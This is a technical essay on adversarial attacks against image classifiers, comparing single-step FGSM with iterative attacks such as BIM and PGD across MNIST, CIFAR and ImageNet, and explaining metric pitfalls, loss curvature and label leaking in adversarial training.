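Carlini and Wagner measured average-case success rates of 42% on MNIST and 51% on CIFAR-10 for FGSM. An attack that misses its target about half the time would cause some error on nearly every image but almost never produce all nine incorrect classes. A best-case rate near 100% and a worst-case rate near zero are therefore both weak evidence of how reliably an attack reaches a given target.

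The gap between average-case and worst-case success grows with the number of classes. With 999 wrong labels and the same assumptions, an attack that reaches each label 99% of the time would have a worst-case success rate of about 0.004%. Worst-case rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are therefore not directly comparable.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the nine attempts are not independent and some labels are harder to target than others. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports targeted success rates on CIFAR-100 for an attack built without the victim model's gradients. Against one network, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time when the target was "bicycle" and 14.6% when it was "road". The gap was similar on the other four networks tested, so it probably depends more on the labels than on the particular network.

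Labels similar to the original are also easier to reach. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) studied about 289,000 adversarial images that fooled a model other than the one used to make them. When the original image showed a member of the cat family, the fooled model chose another of the 13 cat-family classes 51% of the time, compared with about 1% if it had picked a wrong label at random.

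Difficulty also depends on the image. An attack may be able to change the model's prediction to many different target classes when the model barely classifies the original image correctly, but to only a few when the image is very typical of its class.

If some labels are harder to reach than others but all images are alike, the gap between the best and worst cases is even wider than in the table. For example, an attack that always reaches the same four labels and never the other five has an average-case rate of 44%, a best-case rate of 100% and a worst-case rate of 0%. If images differ but labels do not, the gap is narrower. An attack that reaches all nine labels on 42% of images and none on the rest has a rate of 42% in all three cases.

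An average-case success rate of 42% is compatible with any best-case rate from 42% to 100% and any worst-case rate from 0% to 42%, so researchers have to measure the best and worst cases directly.

The meaning of a failure also depends on whether the attack limits the distance from the original image. At a fixed budget, an attack may fail because no image within the budget is classified as the target. Without a limit, as Carlini and colleagues point out, an attack could always succeed by turning the image into a real example of the target class. Every failure of an unlimited attack is therefore a failure of the search, and a low worst-case success rate for such an attack is not evidence about the model's robustness.

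### Mean distances that leave out the failures

Harder targets produce more failures, so the bias in a mean taken over successes only tends to grow from the best case to the worst. In this invented example, two minimum-norm attacks try to reach the hardest label for each of five images:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Image 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Image 3 | 0.05 | failed |
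| Image 4 | 0.08 | failed |
| Image 5 | 0.11 | failed |
| Success rate | 100% | 40% |
| Mean over successes | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Median, with failures as infinite | 0.05 | infinite |

Attack B does worse on every image, yet its mean is a third lower.

Carlini and Wagner tested several loss functions on MNIST using the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With the logit-based loss they eventually chose, the attack always succeeded. As expected, its mean distance rose from 1.94 in the best case to 3.47 in the average case and 6.03 in the worst.

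When the same loss used softmax probabilities in place of logits, the mean distance fell from 4.55 in the best case to 3.22 in the average case and 2.93 in the worst case, while the success rate fell from 80% to 44% to 18%. The distances alone would suggest that harder targets need smaller changes, and the worst-case mean would make this loss look twice as precise as the one that never failed.

Carlini and Wagner print the success rate beside every mean, which lets a reader spot the problem. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also averages over successes only, but it reports robust accuracy at five budgets per model. Either addition shows when an attack is failing. To compare distances, one can average over the images that both attacks break. In the example above, these are images 1 and 2, and the means are 0.03 for attack A and 0.04 for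 attack B, which ranks the two correctly. However, this comparison covers only the easier images.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, instead score attacks by the median over all images for most distance measures. An attack that fails on more than half the images has no finite median, so they leave its entry blank. A blank is less misleading than a small mean, but it doesn't distinguish an attack that succeeds on 45% of images from one that never succeeds, so the success rate is still needed. Alternatively, Carlini and colleagues suggest setting and stating a maximum distance, and counting anything beyond it as a failure.

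Images that the model already misclassifies also lower the best-case mean, because they count as distance zero. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 model was 80% accurate, and they attacked the first 1,000 test images, including any it misclassified. If about 200 of those distances were zero, the best-case mean over the other 800 images would be 25% higher than the mean over all 1,000. The worst case is largely unaffected, because the label the model already gives is unlikely to be the hardest to reach. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by using only correctly classified images.

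### Which case answers which question

A claim that a model resists adversarial images requires best-case results, because one reachable wrong label is enough to cause an error. Robust accuracy on public leaderboards is a best-case measure. It should be measured with a strong untargeted attack, targeted attacks on many labels, or preferably both.

On ImageNet, though, an error can be too minor to matter for some uses. Ozbulak and colleagues found that about 71% of their adversarial images received one of the five labels that had been most likely for the original photograph. Of those made from pictures of dogs and other canines, 85% received the label of another canine. One solution is to count an attack as successful only if the new label lies outside the original group, as when a beagle is labeled a truck rather than a terrier.

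Another response is to report only targeted attacks, as *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) did for a defence of the same name on ImageNet. This narrows the claim considerably because, as *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) notes, targeted attacks are harder to carry out. Even the narrower claim did not hold. Brendel and colleagues list the claimed accuracy as 27.9% at 16/255 and the lowest accuracy measured by others as 0.6%.

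The choice of case can also change which of two models looks more robust. Gowal and colleagues compared two ImageNet models, one with extra layers meant to remove noise. In earlier tests with random targets, the model with these layers had looked more robust. Under MultiTargeted, which counts any misclassification as a success, the two were about equally robust. Both results can be correct, because the extra layers may reduce the number of wrong labels an attack can reach without protecting more images from misclassification altogether.

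If the attacker wants one specific error, the relevant figure is the success rate for that error. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. An average over random targets would be a poor substitute because targets such as "road" and "bicycle" differ so much. The average case is useful when the attacker's target is unknown and could be any class.

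The worst case measures whether an attacker can produce every possible error on demand. This is a demanding test of an attack, and it helps compare two attacks that both score 100% in the best case. It is a poor test of a defence, because blocking just one target label on each image reduces the worst-case success rate to zero even if the attacker can still produce all the others.

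## What the two attacks achieve on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM, BIM and their own L-infinity attack on all three datasets. Each attack caused nearly every image to be misclassified. When the target was a particular label, BIM still almost always succeeded, but FGSM succeeded only about half the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and almost never on ImageNet. In tests from 2025 and 2026, which use newer models and fixed perturbation budgets, the iterative attack still usually does much more damage to undefended models than the single-step attack.

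### The 2016 experiment

Carlini and Wagner trained one small convolutional network for MNIST and another for CIFAR-10. The MNIST network was 99.5% accurate. The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, while the best at the time reached 95%, and it overfitted badly, scoring 98% on its training images. They accepted this weakness to match the networks in an earlier paper whose defence they were testing. For ImageNet they used Inception v3, a much larger pre-trained network that takes photographs of 299 by 299 pixels and has the correct label among its top five for 96% of them. None of the three networks had any defence against attacks.

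The results come from 1,000 images per dataset, using the budget search described earlier for FGSM and BIM. An attack counted as a success if it reached the target label, however large the change, so the success rates don't measure whether it can do so within a limit such as 8/255.

| Dataset and case | FGSM success | FGSM mean distance | BIM success | BIM mean distance | Carlini and Wagner mean distance |
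|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, best | 100% | 0.22 | 100% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, average | 42% | 0.26 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| MNIST, worst | 0% | none | 100% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, best | 99% | 0.015 | 100% | 0.0078 | 0.0092 |
| CIFAR-10, average | 51% | 0.029 | 100% | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, worst | 1% | 0.34 | 100% | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 100% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
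| ImageNet, average | 2% | 0.064 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| ImageNet, least likely label | 0% | none | 98% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Distances are on the 0 to 1 scale, and the means include only successful attacks. Carlini and Wagner's own attack succeeded 100% of the time in every row. The ImageNet rows follow the paper's column headings.

### Reading the distances and success rates

The average case is the most informative comparison because the choice of target alone doesn't fix either attack's success rate at 0% or 100%. On CIFAR-10, BIM reached every target with a mean change of 0.014, while FGSM reached half of them with a mean change of 0.029. On MNIST the distances were proportionally closer, at 0.19 for BIM and 0.26 for FGSM. FGSM's means probably understate the change it needs on both datasets, since they leave out the targets it failed to reach.

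The earlier calculation with nine independent attempts predicts all of FGSM's best-case and worst-case success rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to within one percentage point, given its average-case rates.

Two of FGSM's mean distances are averages over very few images. The worst-case figure of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 comes from 1% of the images, or about ten, so it is not comparable to BIM's 0.023, which covers all 1,000. It equals 87 levels out of 255, far above the usual budget of 8. The average-case figure of 0.064 on ImageNet comes from about 20 images. It is about 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, so FGSM's success rate within that budget was probably even lower than 2%.

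The three attacks tie at 0.004 on untargeted ImageNet attacks because that is one pixel level (1/255), the smallest possible change to a stored image. If all the distances are whole numbers of levels, a mean that rounds to 0.004 implies that at least 85% of the photographs needed a change of only one level. The tie shows that Inception v3 was extremely fragile, but it is not evidence that FGSM is as precise as the other attacks, because a more precise attack would also have scored 0.004.

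In the best case on CIFAR-10, BIM found changes about 15% smaller than Carlini and Wagner's attack (0.0078 against 0.0092). This contradicts their statement that their attacks find closer adversarial images than earlier attacks on every dataset. Their attack may have done worse partly because it lowers its threshold by 10% at a time, so it can stop at a change about 11% larger than necessary. Rounding also matters more when the change is only about two pixel levels. Elsewhere their attack is equal or better, and its advantage over BIM is largest on ImageNet, where BIM needed a change three times as large to reach the least likely label.

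They also write that they can give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one level. But their mean distortion is about 1.5 levels for a random target label and 2.6 for the least likely one, so the claim can hold for some photographs and labels, but not in general.

Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing distances between models. BIM's average-case distance is almost 14 times larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but the customary budget is also about ten times larger, for the reasons given earlier. As a share of each dataset's customary budget, this distance is 63% on MNIST, 45% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on ImageNet. By that measure, the three undefended networks look about equally weak.

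### Why targeted FGSM may collapse on ImageNet

FGSM's average-case success rate falls from 42% on MNIST and 51% on CIFAR-10 to 2% on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner say that earlier attacks do worse on harder tasks "due to the complexity of the model", but they report no experiment that tests this. Their explanation also fits only part of their data, since untargeted FGSM succeeded on every ImageNet photograph with the smallest possible change, and BIM's success rate fell by only one or two percentage points.

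The number of classes probably accounts for some of the fall. On MNIST, a rate of 42% means that FGSM could reach about four of the nine wrong labels for a typical image. On CIFAR-10 it could reach between four and five. On ImageNet, a rate of 2% means about 20 of the 999 wrong labels, which is more labels per image than on the other datasets but a much smaller share of the total. A target on ImageNet also has more competing classes. A step that makes "beagle" more likely may make several other dog breeds even more likely, so the classifier picks one of those instead.

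The network also changed, to Inception v3, which is much deeper than the other two. Its gradient at the original photograph may be a poor guide even a short distance away, which would hurt FGSM much more than BIM.

Image size is another possible explanation. Small changes add up across an image, and an ImageNet photograph has about 87 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image. Changing pixel values by one level was enough to change the label of most photographs. FGSM cannot take a smaller step on a stored image, so it may step past the region where the classifier would assign the target label.

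BIM reached 99% of random targets on the same network, so FGSM failed because a single gradient was not enough to find the target labels, not because they were out of reach. The data cannot separate the effects of the number of classes, the architecture and the image size, because Carlini and Wagner used one network per dataset and all three changed together. Separating them would require training the same architecture on the same photographs with different numbers of classes and at different resolutions, then running targeted FGSM on each version.

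### Undefended models in 2025 and 2026

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran FGSM and PGD on the same undefended networks for four datasets in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports results for FGSM and BIM on three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer. Vision transformers split an image into patches and process them together, instead of sliding small filters across the image.

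All attacks in the table below are untargeted. The budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 each have 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has 200.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under the iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 98.1% | 16.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 99.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
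| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.5% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.1% | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 65.6% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.2% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 51.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 65.9% | 9.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | DeiT, tiny | 64.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | DeiT, small | 80.9% | 40.7% | 6.5% |
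| ImageNet-100 | DeiT, base | 81.5% | 45.4% | 11.0% |

The iterative attack in the first eight rows is PGD, with 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on the other datasets. The DeiT rows use BIM with 10 steps. The iterative attack is stronger than FGSM on every model, by only 0.4 percentage points for ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, where FGSM already succeeds on almost every image, and by 34 points for the two larger transformers.

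The base DeiT looks more than twice as robust as the tiny one under FGSM, but most of this apparent robustness disappears under stronger attacks. At the same budget, a version of BIM with momentum, which combines each new gradient with earlier ones, reduces accuracy to 1.7% on the base model and 0.1% on the tiny one. Ten steps of ordinary BIM were therefore not enough to find all the adversarial images that exist. The same source reports PGD results at a budget of 0.1, about three times larger, so its PGD and FGSM figures cannot be compared fairly.

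That source also reports a case where a single-step attack beats an iterative one. Its own models save computation by processing only selected parts of an image. On the small model that keeps the least of each image, ten-step BIM leaves 41.5% accuracy, while a single-step attack from a random starting point leaves 32.0%. Ordinary FGSM leaves 59.2%, and BIM with momentum leaves 16.6%. BIM probably got stuck on this model. More steps usually make an attack stronger, but accuracy under one iterative attack can still be far too high an estimate of worst-case accuracy.

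FGSM's results also vary much more between models than PGD's. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, measured accuracies under FGSM of 50.7% for a ResNet-56 and 22.6% for a vision transformer, both on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Together with the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table, these four undefended models range from about 15% to 51% accuracy under the same attack at the same budget. The ResNet-56 still had 20.9% accuracy at 64/255, eight times the usual budget.

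A linear model behaves differently. Korotkova and Katrutsa found that FGSM reduced the accuracy of a ten-class logistic regression model on MNIST from 92.7% to 16.6% at a budget of 0.05 and to 0.4% at 0.1.

Their tables don't show whether single-step or iterative attacks are stronger, because the PGD rows use an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the pixel changes, and the FGSM rows do not. For the ResNet-56 at "8/255", they list 50.7% accuracy under FGSM and 94.2% under ten-step PGD. At that setting, FGSM may change each of the 3,072 values by 8/255, while PGD's changes to the whole image may total only 8/255.

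### Targeted attacks and the number of classes

Carlini and Wagner tested whether an attack can reach a chosen label, which the untargeted figures above do not measure. Ma and colleagues ran targeted versions of both attacks, but they report the model's remaining accuracy, not how often it gave the target label. If the target for a cat image is "truck", accuracy falls by the same amount whether the model labels the image a truck or a dog.

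Their targeted PGD attack left an accuracy of 10.0% on both CIFAR-10 networks, 1.1% and 1.2% on CIFAR-100, and 0.5% and 0.8% on TinyImageNet. These figures are close to one divided by the number of classes, as expected if the attack pushed every image towards the same label and nearly always succeeded, because images that truly belong to that class would still be classified correctly. Targeted FGSM left 19.1% and 28.3% on CIFAR-10, so it failed more often, but the accuracies do not show how much more often.

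CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have images of the same size, and Ma and colleagues attacked the same two architectures on both, so their results come closer to isolating the effect of the number of classes than Carlini and Wagner's do. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, accuracy under untargeted FGSM fell from 15.4% to 3.8% on ResNet-18 and from 14.8% to 13.8% on WideResNet-28-10. The comparison is rough because accuracy without an attack was also much lower on CIFAR-100. Still, it suggests that extra classes don't protect a model from untargeted FGSM, which fits the 100% untargeted success rate on ImageNet. It remains unclear whether extra classes explain the collapse in targeted FGSM's success rate.

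For models that connect images with text, the available evidence covers only iterative attacks, so it does not show how much damage a single step would do. One such model, CLIP, labels an image by comparing it with short written descriptions of the classes. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports that ten steps of PGD at a budget of just 1/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy from 85.1% to 0.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.1% to 0.3% on CIFAR-100.

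### Models with some robustness

The gap between the two attacks narrows on models trained to resist them. Ma and colleagues also tested networks trained on PGD images, using the same budgets. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 47.4% and 51.6% under FGSM and 42.1% and 41.5% under PGD. The attacks rank these networks differently, with the second about four points more accurate under FGSM but slightly less accurate under PGD. Across all four datasets, accuracy under the two attacks differed by 0.7 to 10.1 percentage points.

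The gap can also depend on the budget. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared the changes that FGSM and seven-step PGD made to images when attacking fine-tuned models. At small budgets, the changes were very similar. As the budget grew, they became less alike, and the loss FGSM achieved fell relative to PGD's.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) plots accuracy under both attacks at 41 budgets up to 0.4 on MNIST, and at 35 budgets up to 17/255 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Imagenette contains ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, here at 64 by 64 pixels. The six models combined three ways of choosing the final label with two ways of training the rest of the network. One training method added a penalty when a little random noise changed the network's internal output too much.

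On MNIST at a budget of 0.20, their most robust model kept about 81% accuracy under FGSM but only 53% under PGD. That model was trained with the penalty and classified each image by comparing it with one learned example per class. At the same budget, PGD reduced the accuracy of every model trained without the penalty to nearly zero.

On Imagenette, the most accurate model depended on the attack. Under FGSM, the model that compares images with learned examples was the most accurate at budgets of about 4/255 and above, and at 17/255 it kept 10.8% accuracy against 3.7% for the next best model. Under PGD, a model with a linear support vector machine, which separates classes by as wide a margin as possible, was the most accurate at the budgets where any model kept substantial accuracy. Both models used the penalty. Even the PGD ranking is somewhat uncertain, because Khan and colleagues used only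 one random start and attacked the two types of model with different loss functions.

On the most robust models, the choice of iterative attack matters about as much as the choice between FGSM and PGD does in Ma and colleagues' results. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 leading models from the RobustBench leaderboard on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including several vision transformers. Compared with AutoAttack, 100-step PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss overestimated robust accuracy on every model, by 2.0 to 9.2 percentage points. The largest error was on an ImageNet model, which kept 67.6% accuracy under PGD and 58.3% under AutoAttack. Changing only PGD's loss function lowered the 67.6% to 59.2%. Replacing FGSM with PGD is a necessary improvement to a robustness test, but one standard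 PGD run can still overestimate robust accuracy by several points.

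## Why one step fails on ordinarily trained models

FGSM computes its gradient only at the original image, so changing ε only moves the adversarial image along a straight ray from the original, apart from clipping. FGSM fails at every budget if the model classifies every image on that ray correctly. It also fails at a particular budget if the ray has passed through a misclassified region and returned to a correctly classified one.

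### A two-pixel example

Suppose an attacker changes two pixels by a and b, and the correct logit exceeds the only other logit by a margin of

m = 0.12 − a − 0.1b + 10ab

The attack succeeds when m is below 0. At the original image, the slope of m is −1 for the first pixel and −0.1 for the second, so raising either one lowers the margin. FGSM therefore raises both by ε, which gives

m = 0.12 − 1.1ε + 10ε²

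The linear approximation drops the last term and predicts success at a budget of about 0.109. With that term included, m reaches its minimum of about 0.0898 at ε = 0.055 and is back at 0.12 by ε = 0.11. Because m never reaches zero, the single step fails at every budget.

The slope for the second pixel is −0.1 + 10a, which turns positive once a exceeds 0.01. From then on, the attacker should lower that pixel. An iterative attack makes this correction, as this run with steps of 0.02 shows:

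| Step | a | b | Margin m | Slope for the second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.120 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.102 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.050 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.012 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.034 | 0.9 |

The smallest change that works raises the first pixel and lowers the second by about 0.073 each. The run above ends at 0.10, which is 36% further than necessary, partly because its last step is coarse. With very small steps, the attack would first succeed at about 0.079. A tight budget can also keep the change close to the minimum. If the attacker clips both changes to 0.075, the attack succeeds after six steps of 0.02.

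FGSM fails here partly because it uses only the gradient's sign. The second pixel's gradient is a tenth of the first's, yet FGSM moves both pixels equally far. A single step proportional to the gradient would succeed at a budget of about 0.138. On a real image, thousands of pixels may have weak gradients whose signs are correct only over a very short distance.

### Stepping too far

If the margin in this example starts at 0.02 instead of 0.12, FGSM succeeds at budgets between about 0.023 and 0.087 and fails at larger ones. Someone who tested only at 0.1 would count the image as robust, although FGSM succeeds with a budget less than a quarter as large.

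Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found gaps like this in a real network. They moved one photograph along the gradient of one network, VGG-16, and classified the results with another, ResNet-152. As the change grew, the label went from right to wrong three times, returning to right in between. This test used only one image and a different network's gradient, so it doesn't show how often FGSM overshoots. A single-step attack also overshot in the ImageNet test described earlier, where the model misclassified some images at a budget of 8 but not at 16.

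### One step and many steps on ImageNet

That test used an undefended Inception v3 network that classified about 78% of unaltered images correctly. Kurakin and colleagues altered each image to push the network toward the least likely label for that image, in either one step or several. The table shows how often the network still gave the correct label, so any wrong label lowers these figures, even if it isn't the target.

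| Budget out of 255 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after one step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Accuracy after the iterative attack | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The network's accuracies under the two attacks differ by 7.5 percentage points at a budget of 2, where the iterative attack takes two or three steps, and by 28.8 points at a budget of 16, where it takes 20. Raising the budget above 4 does not make the single-step attack more effective, even though adversarial images exist within the larger budgets for almost every photograph. A deeper version of the network had similarly flat accuracy under the single-step attack, between 30.0% and 33.5%.

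Untargeted FGSM also levels off, with an error rate of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32. Kurakin and colleagues found in their physical-world paper that accuracy falls to almost zero only as the budget approaches 128, when the noise makes the images unrecognisable to people.

These results are hard to reconcile with Carlini and Wagner's finding that untargeted FGSM succeeded on every ImageNet photograph on the same architecture, with a mean change of one pixel level. They counted an attack as successful at any budget, but with a mean that small, very few photographs can have needed a large budget. Kurakin's results are probably a better guide to FGSM at a fixed budget, since they cover 50,000 images instead of 1,000.

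The number of steps also doesn't explain the whole difference. Untargeted BIM still left accuracy at 25.9% with a budget of 16. In a separate test on 1,000 images and four Inception networks, the error rate at that budget was 62% to 70% for FGSM, 73% to 79% for untargeted BIM, and at least 99% for the iterative attack that targets the least likely label. Kurakin and colleagues don't explain why untargeted BIM levels off. The images it fails on are still vulnerable, because the least-likely-label attack breaks nearly all of them within the same budget. The loss an attack optimizes can therefore matter as much as the number of steps.

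### Why a chosen label is harder to reach

A targeted attack on ImageNet usually has to reach a much smaller region than an untargeted one, because only one of the 999 wrong labels counts as a success.

The starting gradient also contains little information about most of the competing labels. For a target label t, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = p₁∇z₁ + … + pₘ∇zₘ − ∇zₜ

where each p is a label's probability and each z is its logit. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, all the other labels together have only 1% of the weight in the sum. A step that lowers this loss therefore raises the target logit and lowers the correct one, but does almost nothing to stop a third label from rising faster. If that third label reaches a probability of 60%, it gets 60% of the weight in the next gradient, and an iterative attack starts to push it down. A single-step attack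 has no next gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that a single step towards a chosen class might succeed less often when there are more classes. They had tried such steps on random noise with a CIFAR-10 network. The success rate was 100% for frogs and trucks but 24.7% for airplanes, and it averaged 75.3% over the ten classes.

Liu and colleagues measured the problem on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks. They chose target labels very different from the true ones and allowed large pixel changes, with a root mean square of about 23 on the 0–255 scale.

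- One step towards the target produced the target label about 1% of the time, even on the network that supplied the gradient.
- An iterative attack with 100 steps always produced the target label, with changes of about the same average size.
- Untargeted FGSM, also with changes of about this size, reduced accuracy to between 0% and 13%.

The targeted single-step attack used the gradient itself instead of its sign, so discarding the gradient's size cannot explain the failure. For most images, no amount of distortion produced the target label.

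Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to searching along a single line, which passes through few labels. They illustrated this by varying a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one. Across this plane of images, each of the five networks produced only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 labels. This is only indirect evidence, because the gradient was untargeted. A targeted attack follows a different line for each target, and that line may pass through labels that are absent from this plane. The 1% success rate is more direct evidence that the line for a given target usually misses that target.

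### Measuring how much the loss bends

FGSM works well when the loss is close to linear within the budget. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the departure from linearity by the largest error of the linear approximation:

γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − (g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ)|, over all changes δ within the budget

The linear approximation can overestimate the loss of FGSM's image by at most γ and underestimate the loss of the highest-loss image within the budget by at most γ. If clipping to valid pixel values plays no role, FGSM's loss is therefore at most 2γ below the maximum.

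The same measure applies to the margin in the two-pixel example, where γ is 10ε². At a budget of ε = 0.01, γ is 0.001, so FGSM is almost optimal. At ε = 0.1, γ is 0.1, nearly as large as the original margin of 0.12.

The loss of an ordinarily trained network is much less linear than that of a robust one. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images by adding different random noise to two copies of each image and blending the copies. If the loss were linear, the loss of the blend would equal the same blend of the two losses. The average squared difference was about 100 times larger for an ordinary model than for robust ones, so the typical difference was about ten times larger. Because the noise was random, this is a milder test than γ, which is based on the worst change.

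*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) measured curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. Many networks consist of linear pieces and have almost no curvature at any single point, so the paper compared gradients at points a short distance apart. On 100 test images each from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 had high curvature in a few directions. After a few more epochs of training on images from an iterative attack, its curvature was much lower.

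They also measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255:

| Model | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The ordinary model's accuracy is 37.8 percentage points higher under FGSM than under 20-step PGD, but the fine-tuned model's is only 4.1 points higher. This supports curvature as the reason FGSM fails, since both models have the same architecture and the gap shrank along with the curvature. Training on single-step attacks can have the opposite effect.

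A more direct test is to follow the gradient during an attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran 20-step PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing and measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On the ordinary network, the gradients were moderately aligned at first and became less so during the attack. The later decline may partly come from the attack moving back and forth around a maximum. Durgule also found similar alignment in robust models with quite different accuracies under attack, so alignment is not a substitute for measuring robustness.

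*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) reports a related difference on CIFAR-10, where the internal values of an ordinary ResNet-18 changed more from one attack step to the next than those of a robust one.

Curvature can make a model more vulnerable while making FGSM less effective. In the two-pixel example, removing the curved term 10ab would raise the smallest successful change from 0.073 to 0.109, but FGSM would then find it. For losses with a quadratic approximation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive bounds on the smallest change that fools the model, and these bounds fall as curvature increases with the gradient held fixed.

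### Are neural networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial images exist because neural networks are too linear, and cited FGSM's success as evidence. The attack caused an error rate of 89.4% on an MNIST network at a budget of 0.25, and 87.15% on a CIFAR-10 network at 0.1. They also perturbed an image of a handwritten 4 by varying amounts along FGSM's direction, and found that the logits changed in nearly straight segments.

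FGSM's failures on other networks, including Inception v3, count against the part of this explanation that says one gradient is enough to find adversarial images. FGSM needs at least the signs of the starting gradient to stay correct across the whole budget for most pixels that matter. The argument that many small changes add up does not depend on this, so the Inception v3 evidence does not count against it.

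Carlini and Wagner drew straight lines from 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to adversarial images that their own attack had found. The target logit rose almost linearly along these lines, with a correlation above 0.9. A good straight direction can therefore exist even when FGSM does not find it.

The two-pixel example behaves in the same way. The margin falls almost linearly along the line to the smallest successful change, with a correlation of 0.99. But at the original image, the margin falls faster in FGSM's direction (1.1 per unit of ε) than along that line (0.9), so the starting gradient leads to the direction that fails.

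Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues object more directly, arguing that linearity improves robustness. To test this, they trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial images. At 8/255, the penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. This is good evidence that excessive linearity alone does not make ordinary networks fragile. A linear loss is dangerous only when it is so steep that changes within the budget can alter the predicted label.

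## Why one step misleads on models trained against it

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial images paired with their correct labels. The developer makes new ones at every training step, because each update changes the weights and therefore the gradient. The aim is to find weights that

minimise the average, over the training images, of max L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ within the budget

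An attack approximates that maximum, and a single-step attack takes by far the least computation. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) report that one epoch of training on CIFAR-10 (a pass through all the training images) took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM. This roughly fourfold difference is expected, since each update needs eight backward passes with PGD and two with FGSM.

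Training on single-step adversarial images saves computation, but it can make later single-step tests of the model misleading. A network trained this way may classify single-step images almost perfectly and still fail on nearly every image from an iterative attack.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 networks on ImageNet in batches of 32 images, and replaced half of each batch with single-step adversarial versions. They drew a new budget for each image, up to 16/255, because networks trained at one fixed budget resisted only that budget. The network that they trained and tested on FGSM was more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones:

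| Attack in training and testing | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

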